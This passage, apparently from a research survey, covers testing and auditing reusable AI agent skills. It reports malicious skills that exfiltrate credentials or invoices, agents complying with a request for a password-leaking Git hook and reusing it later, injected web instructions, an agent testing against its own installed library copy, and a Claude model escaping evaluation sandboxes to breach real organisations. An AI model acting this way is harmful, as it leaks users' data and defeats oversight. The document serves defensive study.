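A skill can also fail when a task resembles the old one but has different requirements. In one example from SWE-Skills-Bench, a skill provided templates for automated workflows on GitHub. The task specified four files in a `ci/` folder, but the skill's template for this kind of file used `.github/workflows/`, which is the correct location when a project runs its own workflows. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put the files where the task specified and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it put them under `.github/workflows/ci/` and failed 14.

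In 118 pairs, the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of these, the verifier reported missing or misplaced files for the run with the skill but not for the run without it.

Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, tried to produce such conflicts and mostly failed. The stored procedure for buying almonds and rice crackers as cheaply as possible was to find the cheapest valid product of each type and add the two prices. Cao then changed the task so that following the procedure literally would give a wrong answer. In one version, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest crackers cost $8 together, but a discount brought a more expensive pair down to $7. Other versions asked for several units of each product, replaced search results with a complete table, or split the discount information between the table and a general rule.

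In all 32 runs, the small model Qwen3-8B found the $7 pair and never made the mistake expected from following the old procedure. An outdated procedure in the model's context therefore does not always cause an error.

This result rests on few relevant runs, though. Eight of the 32 runs were controls without any procedure, and some of the tasks contained no conflict. Only three runs combined a stored procedure with the first discount task, and three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The model had also made an unexplained error in an earlier pilot. With each of two stored procedures, it chose expensive almonds and spent $36.80, while without a procedure it found the correct total of $20.00. Neither procedure recommended the expensive product, and 18 follow-up runs did not establish a recurring pattern.

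Cao suggests that the model may have coped because each short prompt contained all the information it needed. The GitHub case shows that clear information is not always enough, since that task also stated the correct folder. One difference is that the GitHub skill included a template to copy, while Cao's procedure gave only general steps. Han and colleagues draw a similar lesson and advise against fixed paths and values in skills.

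### Skills that pass alone and fail together

So far, we have assumed that the agent has only one skill. In a library, skills call one another and share files, and the agent must choose among them. Elaine Weyuker's paper *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) explains why testing parts separately cannot establish how they will work together. It lists properties that any reasonable definition of adequate testing should have, and two of them concern programs made of parts.

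The anticomposition axiom states that a set of tests can be adequate for a program P, and P's outputs on those tests can be adequate for testing a program Q, yet the original set can still be inadequate for testing P followed by Q.

For example, suppose the repaired invoice skill adds "-2" to a file's name if the archive already has a file of that name. A second skill totals the archived invoices, converting an invoice's amount to dollars if its file's name ends in "EUR". A set of tests is adequate here if it covers every path through a program. Each skill has two paths, and the first two rows of the table cover both paths of both skills.

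| Invoice | Name in the archive | Total | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate name, in dollars | A17-2.pdf | Correct | Yes |
| New name, in euros | B07-EUR.pdf | Correct | Yes |
| New name, in dollars | A18.pdf | Correct | No |
| Duplicate name, in euros | B07-EUR-2.pdf | Wrong, because the name no longer ends in "EUR" | No |

Conversely, tests that are adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts, a principle known as the antidecomposition axiom. Suppose a larger workflow converts every date to the American format before it calls the invoice skill. Even if the firm tested that workflow with suppliers from every country, the invoice skill would never receive a European date. If an agent later saved the invoice step as a separate skill, the workflow's test results would not show whether the skill could handle European dates. This problem can affect systems that extract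 skills from successful runs, such as Agent Skill Induction.

Testing every combination of skills is impractical. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs, even ignoring order and larger groups. *TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the library that the agent would actually use. Its agent answers questions about series of measurements, such as whether a recording contains an anomaly, and writes new Python tools to deal with its mistakes. Each tool must first pass a quick check by correcting at least one earlier mistake and breaking few correct answers. The surviving tools then go through a second test as a set, because tools that seem harmless separately can interfere with each other.

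In that test, the old library and the new one answer the same validation questions. If the new library fixes h answers and breaks m, it passes the main rule when

h − m > 1.96 √(h + m).

A library that fixes ten answers and breaks two passes, because its net gain of 8 exceeds the required 6.8. If it breaks four, it fails, because the net gain drops to 6 and the threshold rises to 7.3. A library with a smaller net gain can still pass under a second rule if it breaks no more than 10% of the answers. When a library fails, the system removes any clearly harmful tools and retests the rest once.

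Removing the set test did the most damage on the anomaly questions with GPT-5.4-mini. The full system raised accuracy there by 16.25 points, but a version that accepted every candidate library scored 1.25 points below the agent without tools. Across all the main runs, only one accepted library lowered the test score, by 1.27 points. However, Yang and colleagues did not compare admitting tools as a set with admitting them one at a time, so their results do not show how much harm came from interference. More direct evidence comes from the earlier case, in which six skills each passed a separate check but together lowered performance.

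### More skills to choose from

A new skill can make the right skill harder for an agent to find, even if the agent never runs the new one. In the SkillsVote experiments, GPT-5.5 ranked a correct skill first for 89.3% of 75 requests when it searched 5,000 skills, and for 70.7% when it searched 79,141.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents tasks, each with a pool containing the matching skill and some others. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Opening every skill would have given 20% and 1%, so the agents were only somewhat more selective than that. Yet their success on the tasks stayed about the same, partly because related skills also offered useful guidance. An admission test that loads the candidate skill directly therefore measures a situation that may be rare in a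 large library.

When a task needs several skills, success also depends on how the agent is told to combine them. Cheng and colleagues took 41 tasks with at least three skills each and varied the instructions for combining the skills while keeping the skills fixed. Giving a goal for each stage, or a map of which skill needs which other skill's output, worked better than giving only an order of use. The map's advantage over stage goals was concentrated in the 11 tasks with five or six skills, where it added 3.03 to 12.12 percentage points. This advantage is plausible but small. The figures are consistent with three runs per task, which would mean one to four extra successes in 33 runs.

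### State that builds up

A tester resets the sandbox so that every run starts from the same state, while the firm's archive keeps accumulating files. If the repaired invoice skill always adds "-2" to a duplicate's name, it saves the second file named A17.pdf as A17-2.pdf. A supplier that restarts its numbering each year will eventually send a third A17.pdf, and the skill will overwrite the second file with it. A test with only one duplicate doesn't reveal this fault, however often the tester repeats it.

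The agent can also change its surroundings during a single task, as it did in eight of the 13 environment mismatches that Dong and colleagues found. In one, the agent had to add a report generator to openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The project's copy was too old to run with the installed version of Python, so the agent installed a newer copy elsewhere, and its tests passed there. The verifier used the project's copy, where the work failed. In the reference run, the agent repaired the old copy instead of installing a new one.

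To catch such faults, a tester can run a skill many times in a row without a reset, start from a copy of a long-used folder, or repeat the final check in a fresh environment. These tests take longer, and a failure is harder to diagnose because its cause may have occurred several runs earlier.

### How testers can narrow the gap

Varying the test environment is the most direct remedy. A tester could run a skill with three models, three harnesses, two operating systems and two date formats. Of the 36 possible combinations, nine well-chosen ones cover every pair of settings, such as each model with each harness. Those nine would catch any fault that depends on one or two settings but might miss one that depends on three. However, someone has to think of a variation before it can be tested, and nobody did with the date formats.

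Held-out tasks address a different problem, a skill fitted too closely to the tasks used to develop it. But if both sets come from the same source, they share the same gaps. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for robots. New random starting positions in a simulator test new instances of the same setup, but they don't remove the difference between the simulator and the physical robot. The requirements in SWE-Skills-Bench have a related limit because the model derived them from the skills. They test what each skill claims to do, and real requests may not match those claims as closely.

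Another approach is to state the conditions in which a skill may run and have the agent work without it elsewhere. In the example with 85% coverage, if the agent fails 20% of the remaining tasks when working unaided, the overall failure rate is 0.017 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 4.7%, instead of somewhere between 1.7% and 16.7%. This works only if the agent can recognise when the conditions are met. A condition such as "use for invoices" is too broad, and few of the skills in Dong and colleagues' cases were plainly unsuitable, which suggests that conditions about the subject would prevent few failures. "Use only if the supplier's address is in the United States" would have protected the firm, but its author would have needed to know that the country mattered, just as Ariane's engineers would have needed to write down the range of velocities that their software could accept.

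A trial with limited permissions can reveal conditions that nobody has thought of, because it uses real work. The firm could let the invoice skill read the live folder and list the files it would move, while a person makes the moves. The skill would then run on the firm's actual mix of invoices, at least during the trial. About four in five of the European dates that the skill mishandles make it stop with an error, so the first failure would probably be obvious. Someone would investigate and find that the program reads the month first. The firm could then have the skill take the date order from the supplier's country and set aside any invoice whose country it cannot determine. The 03/04/2026 invoice would correctly stay in the folder, and the firm would add a copy to the test files for later versions.

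A trial can miss some failures. If the skill only proposes file moves, the trial cannot show whether it would overwrite a file. A hurried reviewer might also approve the wrong move for a file dated 03/04/2026, which could mean March 4 or April 3. Rare situations may not come up at all. One that occurs once in 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 uses.

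## Can a sandbox test show that a skill is safe?

Suppose the repaired invoice skill also sends a copy of every invoice it archives to an address outside the firm. The right files still end up in the archive and the count is correct, so a verifier that checks only the two folders would approve the skill on every run.

A functional test checks whether a skill does its task, while a safety test checks whether it does anything it shouldn't. Let E be the set of effects of a run, R the effects the task requires, and A the effects the user would allow. The skill works if R ⊆ E, meaning every required effect occurs. It is safe in that run if E ⊆ A, meaning every effect is allowed. For the five test files, R is two file moves. A includes those moves, reading the invoices, and writing a log, but not sending anything to an outside address.

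The second condition is harder to check. A tester can list R before the run and check for each item, but nobody can list everything outside A, so the tester needs a full record of what the skill did. The condition must also hold in every context where the skill will run. If a harmful action depends on a file the sandbox lacks, more runs there will not reveal it.

### Tools that work and are still unsafe

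*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases when an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour. One experiment concerned tools that agents write, save and reuse, which makes them skills.

Each of the 25 test cases had two tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but carried a security risk. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the chosen folder. A tool that doesn't check for such paths would still extract the first archive correctly, so it would pass a functional test based on the first task.

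Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved unsafely on the second task in 56% to 76% of cases, averaging 65.5%. (The paper's introduction has "over 76%", but 76% is the highest figure in its results.) On average, the tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was secure, but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check. Testing the tools alone would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe runs.

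The exact rates are uncertain. Each model was tested on 25 cases, so a single case changes its rate by four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the runs, including its own, and received the lowest unsafe rate. The models tested are also now old. The main comparison has no runs in which the agent did the second task without a saved tool, so it does not show how much of the danger came from reuse.

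Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. Shao and colleagues added malicious code to eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The model that refused most often rejected only 7.28% of the samples. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it rejected 69.0%, which left more than 100 that it did not reject. Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, concluded that agents still reuse unsafe tools and that safety reminders give only superficial protection.

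### How an unsafe success outlives its task

A saved skill can also carry harm from a malicious request into a harmless one. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give an example involving a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work:

1. A user asks a coding agent for a hook that sends local settings files, which can contain passwords, to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the team's standard.
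2. The agent complies, and the system turns the successful run into a skill.
3. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project.
4. The agent finds the skill, follows it, and writes a hook that sends out the settings file.

The last request is harmless, and the agent handles it safely without the saved skill.

To study this process, Mao and colleagues started each task in a new container with a new conversation, so that only the skill library carried over. The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, the agent alternated between sets of three malicious tasks and sets of three related harmless ones until it had done nine of each, and the system updated the library after each set. The agent then did three more harmless tasks in a new session, using only the final library.

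The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Unsafe skills entered the library in all 21. In 19, the agent retrieved at least one of them in the new session, and in 15 (14 by a second judge model's count) the new session included harmful behaviour. The highest rate of harm was 30.7%, or 23 of the 75 new-session tasks. The method SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session with any agent, but with the agent OpenClaw it wrote unsafe skills with very broad instructions that the agent happened never to retrieve.

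When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so the malicious tasks caused most of the harm. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, probably far more than most agents would encounter, but even a few can raise the rate of harm. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, it rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The high starting rate suggests that these two combinations were more vulnerable than most.

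Functional testing would not have solved the problem, because the unsafe libraries were often useful. In 12 of the 15 combinations where harm occurred in the new session, the agent also completed more of its work than it did without learned skills, so a test that compared success with and without the library would have favoured accepting it.

Mao and colleagues therefore added a safety check, SafeEvolve. A model reads each new skill and removes or narrows the unsafe passages, and the system also ranks and retires skills as agents reuse them. With two learning methods on OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced the number of tasks with harm in the new session from 32 of 150 to 6, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which keeps a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks, brought completion back to 52.0%, with harm in 8 tasks. A third version, based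 only on usefulness, reduced harm to 12 tasks and raised completion to 72.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from managing the library better, without looking for unsafe content.

### Four runs to find the cause

Sending data, reading passwords and deleting files are not always wrong. For example, a payment skill has to log in to the bank. A tester needs to know what a particular skill's task permits and whether the skill or the agent caused an action. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, describe a system that treats this as a controlled experiment:

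1. A model infers a skill contract from the skill's description, the user's input and the rules of the setting where the skill will run. The contract allows only what the advertised task needs, so a skill cannot widen it by requesting more permissions.
2. The model reads the whole package and writes a test plan for each passage that might break the contract. A reviewing step discards plans that the package does not support.
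3. An agent attempts the same task with and without the skill, in an ordinary environment and in one with a decoy. The decoy is a fake resource that the task does not need but the suspected behaviour does.
4. The system sets aside effects that also occur without the skill, and checks the rest against the contract.

Suppose a passage in the invoice skill suggests that it might copy saved passwords. The tester uses a fake password file as the decoy and gets these results:

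| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices only | The agent moves two invoices | The agent moves two invoices and writes a log |
| Invoices and a fake password file | The agent moves two invoices | The agent moves two invoices, writes a log and copies the password file into the archive |

Subtracting the left column from the right leaves the log in the first row, and the log and the copied file in the second. The contract allows the log but not the copy. The agent left the password file alone when it worked without the skill, so the skill is responsible for the copy. The decoy was necessary because, as the first row shows, the skill added only the permitted log when there was no password file to copy.

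SkillSentry reports a violation only if the effect occurred, appeared only with the skill, has a basis in the package and falls outside the contract. Failed commands and the agent's own description of what it did do not count, and contact with the decoy is not enough. A final review can withdraw some findings if the advertised task required the action.

In one of the paper's cases, a skill's documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that read the package treated this as true. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything, and the skill deleted them. The files were not deleted in the run without the skill, and a repeat gave the same result.

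### What a 96% detection rate means

On SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of harmful and harmless skills, SkillSentry detected 96.12% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15% of the harmless ones. A Cisco scanner that uses a model to read packages detected 97.03% of the harmful skills but wrongly flagged 53.68% of the harmless ones.

Running skills was not better on every benchmark. On MalSkillBench, the best scanner that only read the packages found 98.73% of harmful skills, while SkillSentry, which runs them, found 94.74%. The scanner's false-positive rate was slightly higher, at 3.88% compared with 2.33%. In a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill and used about 60 times as many input tokens as that scanner.

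The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common harmful skills are. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 100 of them harmful, and SkillSentry performs as it did on SkillTrustBench. It would flag 96 of the harmful skills and miss four. It would also flag about 411 harmless skills, so only 19% of its warnings would be correct.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Reading packages without running them found 80% of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench, with 12% false positives. Running tasks without first reading the package found only 8%. The percentages could come from groups of just 25 skills, where 8% is two skills, but even then the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. An ordinary functional test has the same weakness as running tasks without reading the package, because nobody chose its tasks to bring out a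 suspected harm.

Comparing against runs without the skill and checking for completed effects both reduced false alarms. The full system's false-positive rate averaged 3.24% across SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench. The average rose to 10% without the comparison runs and to 34.09% without the check for completed effects.

### Paths that nobody tested

SkillSentry gives one of three verdicts. "Unsafe" means it confirmed a violation. "No verified violation" means it completed all the required tests and found none. "Unresolved" means it could not test some of the suspicious behaviour.

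Suppose the suspicious passage in the invoice skill takes effect only when the skill is connected to the firm's accounting system, which the sandbox does not include. Recording a pass would then treat a lack of evidence about that passage as evidence that it is safe, however many invoices the skill archives correctly.

The effect of a missed path can be calculated. Let h be the share of harmful skills among the candidates, and r the chance that a test exposes a harmful skill. If the test never gives false alarms, the probability that a skill is harmful after a clean result is

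h(1 − r) / (1 − hr).

Suppose one candidate skill in ten is harmful. If the test cannot expose the harmful behaviour at all, r is 0 and a skill that passes still has a 10% probability of being harmful. That probability falls to 9.3% if the test exposes 8% of harmful skills, as the version of SkillSentry that only ran tasks did, and to 0.4% if it exposes 96%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester has reason to think the test would have exposed the harm.

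If the verdict is unresolved, the firm might still use the skill for archiving, provided it can block the skill's access to the accounting system. It should also keep "unresolved" in the record so that nobody later grants that access based on the earlier test.

Li and colleagues do not report how often SkillSentry returned this verdict or how they counted it in the accuracy figures. This matters because a scanner could keep its false-positive rate low by leaving difficult cases unresolved for someone to examine by hand.

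### When the agent refuses to run the skill

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, also fit the tests to each skill. A model identifies the files, stored state and services the skill might affect, then writes plausible user requests that would involve them. The system puts the necessary files and mock credentials in a sandbox, runs the agent with only that skill enabled, and judges the log. If a run fails too early, the system tries to repair the setup and repeat the run. It returns "uncertain" if the log is incomplete or does not support a confident judgment.

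In a test with 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, the audit detected 44 malicious skills (88%) and wrongly flagged four benign ones (8%). With groups this small, the 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 94% for detection and 3% to 19% for false alarms. The most accurate scanner that only read the packages detected 35 malicious skills and flagged six benign ones. Inspecting a package can also miss behaviour that its author has hidden.

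The audit differs from SkillSentry in how it treats an attempt that the agent blocks. One malicious skill was presented as a tool for tidying up reports but also contained code to send the agent's login details to an outside server. The agent read the code and refused to run it. Lan and Xiao classify such a skill as harmful and note separately that the agent blocked it. Under SkillSentry's rules, the same run would not establish a violation, because nothing harmful happened.

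Rejecting this skill is safer for a skill library, since another model might run the code. But the verdict then depends on someone's interpretation of the code, with no completed effect to confirm it. Runtime Skill Audit also has no matching run without the skill, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent would have taken a suspicious action anyway.

### Do faults found by reading matter in use?

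Agents can also work around ordinary mistakes in a skill. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, looked for places where a skill's parts contradict one another or its environment, such as instructions that describe something the code does not do. They confirmed 1,182 such faults in 575 skills, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. The study examined reliability, not malicious skills.

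The researchers built 49 tasks to find out whether these faults cause failures. Each task depended on a faulty part of a skill, and the researchers made a copy of the skill with only that fault corrected. Three models attempted every task three times with each version, giving 441 pairs of runs. The researchers attributed a failure to the fault if a check related to it failed with the original skill and passed with the corrected one.

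| Model | Runs where the fault caused a failure | Average score, original skill | Average score, corrected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.870 | 0.893 |

The agents opened the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did after reading it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash triggered the fault but still passed the related checks in 56% of its runs.

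Counting a skill's faults without running it therefore overstates how many failures a particular agent will have. But running the skill can miss real faults. A tester who tried each task once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have seen the fault cause a failure only about one time in eight, even though every task was designed to expose it. These rates don't estimate everyday risk, since ordinary tasks may never use the faulty part.

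Of the 97 failures that Fan and colleagues traced to a fault, 41 involved instructions that described something the code did not provide. The skill that was supposed to ask before deleting files had the same kind of fault. The study measured failed work, not harm, but its results are a reason to test whether a skill's code does what its instructions describe, even when one capable agent uses the skill without trouble.

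### The limits of benchmarks and simulations

The detection rates depend on which skills the researchers put in their benchmarks. In Runtime Skill Audit's test set, 31 of the 50 malicious skills involved network use, payments or messaging, but none of the benign skills were listed under these uses. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the audit would flag an honest payment skill. Lan and Xiao based many of the malicious skills on known attacks and generated others, so detection could be worse for a harm nobody has thought of. They chose the benign skills using labels from earlier research and their own review, which may have missed some harmful ones.

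Simulated services have the same gaps in a safety test as in a functional one. SkillSentry uses a language model to simulate the environment, and the model might leave out a reply that would trigger the skill's next, harmful step. Runtime Skill Audit replaces some applications with fixed substitutes. These reliably record what the skill tries to do, but they cannot show what it would do after an unexpected reply from the real service.

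The verdict can also depend on the choice of model. SkillSentry normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write the tests and to judge the evidence. When Li and colleagues tried other combinations, scores averaged 93.57% when the same model did both jobs and 73.89% when different models did them. They attribute part of this gap to the two models interpreting the contract's permissions differently. Using one model avoids such disagreements, but the same mistake can then affect both the tests and the verdict.

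### Testing the isolation

A safety test deliberately gives a skill opportunities to do harm, so it is especially important that nothing can escape from the sandbox. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that containment had failed in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third-party evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, a different one each time.

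*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the evaluations were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments, but a test was misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 runs. These runs tested the models' hacking abilities, so their incident rate does not show how often a skill test would leak. But the incidents do show that an environment described as isolated may not be, and that a leak can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

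Before loading a skill, a tester can check the isolation, for example by trying from inside the sandbox to contact an outside server that the tester controls and to read a marked dummy file on the host computer. Both attempts should fail. The tester should repeat the check whenever the configuration changes, and keep a network log outside the sandbox, where the skill cannot alter it. A leak will expose less if the sandbox contains only dummy passwords and invented invoices.

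Some skills cannot be tested in complete isolation because they need a live service. If the bank has a test system, the firm could let the payment skill connect to it and block every other address. The tester would then have to check that the open connection leads only to the test system and that the login cannot move real money.

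## When should a saved skill be tested again?

The invoice skill archives every invoice dated before 1 April 2026. A year later, someone asks the agent to archive the old invoices again, this time meaning those dated before 1 April 2027. The skill runs without an error and leaves a year's worth of old invoices in the folder. Nobody has edited the skill, and it would still pass all its saved tests, because the tests' expected results use the 2026 date too.

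A pass applies to one version of a skill under the conditions of the test, and either can change. Drift is a change in the world or the agent that makes a once-correct skill wrong. Li notes that skill libraries become outdated as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change.

### Events that call for a retest

| What changes | Example for the invoice skill | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
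| The skill | Someone updates the cut-off date | Everything, since an edit can break a part that worked |
| A dependency | A new version of the PDF library returns the due date before the invoice date | Reading dates from sample invoices |
| A website or service | The accounting system replaces "Germany" with "DE" in its supplier records | The country lookup, using the system's current replies |
| The model | The firm switches to a cheaper model | Any written instructions, and whether the agent still picks the skill for the right tasks |
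| The harness | An update changes when the agent loads instructions | A whole task carried out by the agent, not just the program |
| Permissions | The skill gains access to the accounting system | Any suspicious behaviour that earlier safety tests could not trigger without that access |
| The mix of tasks | The firm takes on more European suppliers | A new sample of real invoices |

An edit to the skill is easy to detect by comparing fingerprints of its files, and a new library by comparing version numbers. These checks miss a change in the mix of tasks. The original invoice skill misreads the dates on European invoices, so if their share rises from 5% to 20%, the skill goes from mishandling 3.8% of all invoices to 15%, even though no software has changed.

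The expected results also need reviewing before each retest. If the firm has changed its definition of an old invoice, rerunning the saved tests only shows whether the skill still follows the previous definition.

### Checking a skill's assumptions with SkillGuard

Outside services often change without notice. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a system that looks for outdated assumptions in a skill without running it. Its main difficulty is that most changes don't matter. For example, if version 2.1 of a library disappears, a skill that only mentions that version in a comment is unaffected, but a skill that installs exactly that version can no longer do so.

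SkillGuard works in five steps:

1. A program searches the skill for 15 kinds of explicit reference, including web addresses, version numbers, imported libraries and configuration files.
2. A model turns these references into a list of assumptions and adds others that the text only implies, such as the format of a service's reply. Most skills yield between 15 and 40 entries.
3. The model labels each entry as operational, if the skill needs it to work, or incidental. SkillGuard drops the incidental ones.
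4. SkillGuard compares the remaining entries with a list of known changes, each with an old and a new value. It reports a violation if an entry matches the old value and concerns the same kind of thing. If there is no such list, SkillGuard consults live evidence, such as public registries of software packages and the replies from web addresses.
5. For each violation, a model drafts two repairs, and SkillGuard keeps the first one that passes a check.

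The researchers tested this on DriftBench, a set of 880 cases. In 281 of them, a change breaks an assumption the skill depends on. A model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 came from public registries and change logs. The remaining 599 cases are controls: 49 unchanged skills, 300 with different formatting, and 250 with a changed value that the skill doesn't depend on.

In tests with known changes, every violation that SkillGuard reported was real with each of the five models it used. It found 24% to 76% of the real changes (its recall), depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.6%. A simpler monitor that checked every address and version, whether or not the skill needed them, had a false-alarm rate of 40% and found 30% of the real changes.

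SkillGuard can miss a change because it never lists the relevant assumption or because it labels that assumption incidental. Two people labelled 200 references by hand, and SkillGuard recognised 83.4% of those that the skills needed.

### What a clean live check is worth

Maintainers rarely have a list of everything that has changed, so the live check is closer to real use. The researchers first recorded which of 49 real skills had drifted and then ran SkillGuard on them.

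| | SkillGuard reported drift | SkillGuard reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill had drifted | 12 | 10 |
| Skill had not drifted | 2 | 25 |

Twelve of SkillGuard's 14 warnings were correct (86% precision), but it found only 12 of the 22 drifted skills (55%). A warning is therefore a good reason to look at a skill, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the skill still works. Of the 35 skills without a warning, 29% had drifted, compared with 45% of all the skills.

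On closer examination, the two apparent false alarms were real drift. This raises SkillGuard's precision, but it also means the researchers' list missed at least two cases of drift and may have missed others that SkillGuard also missed.

A live check also can't detect when the meaning of a service's replies changes. Suppose the accounting system starts filling the "country" field with the location of a supplier's parent company. The address still responds and the field still exists, but the invoice skill now reads some dates in the wrong order. Running the skill on an invoice with a known date would reveal the problem. The live check also relies on public evidence, so it would have little to examine if the accounting system were private.

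SkillGuard's reports help models repair stale skills. When the researchers told a model only that a skill was stale, it repaired the skill in 10% of cases. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 60%, and with SkillGuard's record of the broken assumption, in 78%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the main benefit may come from telling the model what changed, in whatever form. A skill counted as repaired if it contained the new value and no longer contained the old one, but the check didn't run the skill. Changes to how a service handles logins were especially hard to repair, and all three attempts in one group of these cases failed.

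### Checks at the moment of use

Ding and colleagues found that checks at this point are rare. Two systems do part of this checking by assessing whether a skill suits the current situation.

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a contract with a version number. The contract states when the skill applies and what a run that follows it should look like. During training, the system uses the contracts to predict whether each run succeeded. It predicts success if the run broke no mandatory criterion and the criteria it met make up at least 70% of the total weight.

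Suppose a contract for the invoice skill gives a weight of 3 to looking up the supplier's country, 2 to leaving existing files intact, and 1 to writing a log. A run that does the first two but writes no log scores 5/6, or 0.83, so the contract predicts success. The contract may be too lenient if that run misfiled an invoice, and too strict if it predicts failure for a run that succeeds.

After either kind of disagreement, a model may propose a revision to the contract. Skill-V tests the revised contract on stored records of earlier runs and accepts it only if three measures get no worse: how often the contract's verdict differs from the outcome, how many successful runs it rejects, and its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to successes and failures.

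When a new task arrives, Skill-V first retrieves skills whose descriptions resemble it. It then removes those that clearly don't apply, using the contracts and a judge model that must be more than 80% confident. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 71.9% of the time with retrieval alone, 89.1% with the contract checks added, and 95.3% with the judge as well. If the test set had 128 tasks, which would fit these percentages, adding the judge led to eight more successes.

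The requirement that revisions fit earlier runs also seems to matter. Without it, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and the success rate was 75.0%. However, Skill-V trains the agent's model and the library together, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences in training. Another experiment kept the trained model fixed and changed only the library. The success rate was 78.6% without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one, so about 6 points came from changing the library.

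Skill-V does not replace testing a skill before saving it. A new skill becomes available immediately, even if its contract has no testable criteria yet. The system also selects skills only at the start of a task, and the agent keeps them until the end.

*SKILLHARNESS* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) checks conditions at every step. Its agents operate websites and desktop programs, where a pop-up or a malicious message can appear halfway through a task. Each skill has risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before its saved actions run. For example, a guard might require the user's consent before the agent submits data. The system derives the guards from rule violations it detects while the agent practises. During a task, a planning model compares the guards with the current screen. If a guard does not hold, the agent skips the saved actions and works out the next step itself.

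On a benchmark of web tasks with safety rules, 1 of SkillHarness's 46 learned skills broke the rules, compared with 17 of 39 from SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 from Agent Skill Induction. The researchers also tested SkillHarness on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions on web pages. Attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with the full system and in 10.8% when the researchers removed both the guards and the lessons from earlier successes and failures. Those rates are consistent with one and nine successful attacks out of roughly 84. Removing the saved actions changed neither the attack success rate nor the task completion rate. On this benchmark, the benefit seems to have come entirely from the written guidance about when and how to act.

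A guard's reliability depends on the model that interprets it. When the small model MAI-UI-8B ran the agent, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. The guards are also based on dangers that came up during practice, so a new kind of attack may not trigger any of them.

Testing a payment skill before saving it can show that the skill fills in a form correctly, but not whether the page will contain a malicious message when the skill is reused. Skill-V and SkillHarness address this problem, but neither runs the saved skill in a sandbox before reusing it. A skill could therefore suit the request and satisfy every guard but still fail because a library has changed.

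### Reversing a change that went wrong

If a bad edit to a skill gets past the admission test, a system can go back to the earlier version. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a library in which skills call one another and the system reorganises these connections as the agent gains experience. The system uses rollback checks to decide whether to keep a reorganisation. It also keeps a running estimate of each skill's reliability, which affects how often it updates that skill.

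How well rollback works depends on how many results the system waits for. Suppose it reverses a change when success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 percentage points. With three tasks, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. One more failure lowers it by 33 points, which triggers a rollback whether the limit is 5, 20 or 30 points.

A skill that normally works 90% of the time might succeed on all three tasks before an edit. If the edit is harmless, there is still a 27% chance that the skill fails at least one of the next three tasks and the system reverses the edit. If the edit lowers the skill's success rate to 60%, there is a 22% chance that the skill succeeds on all three and the system keeps the edit.

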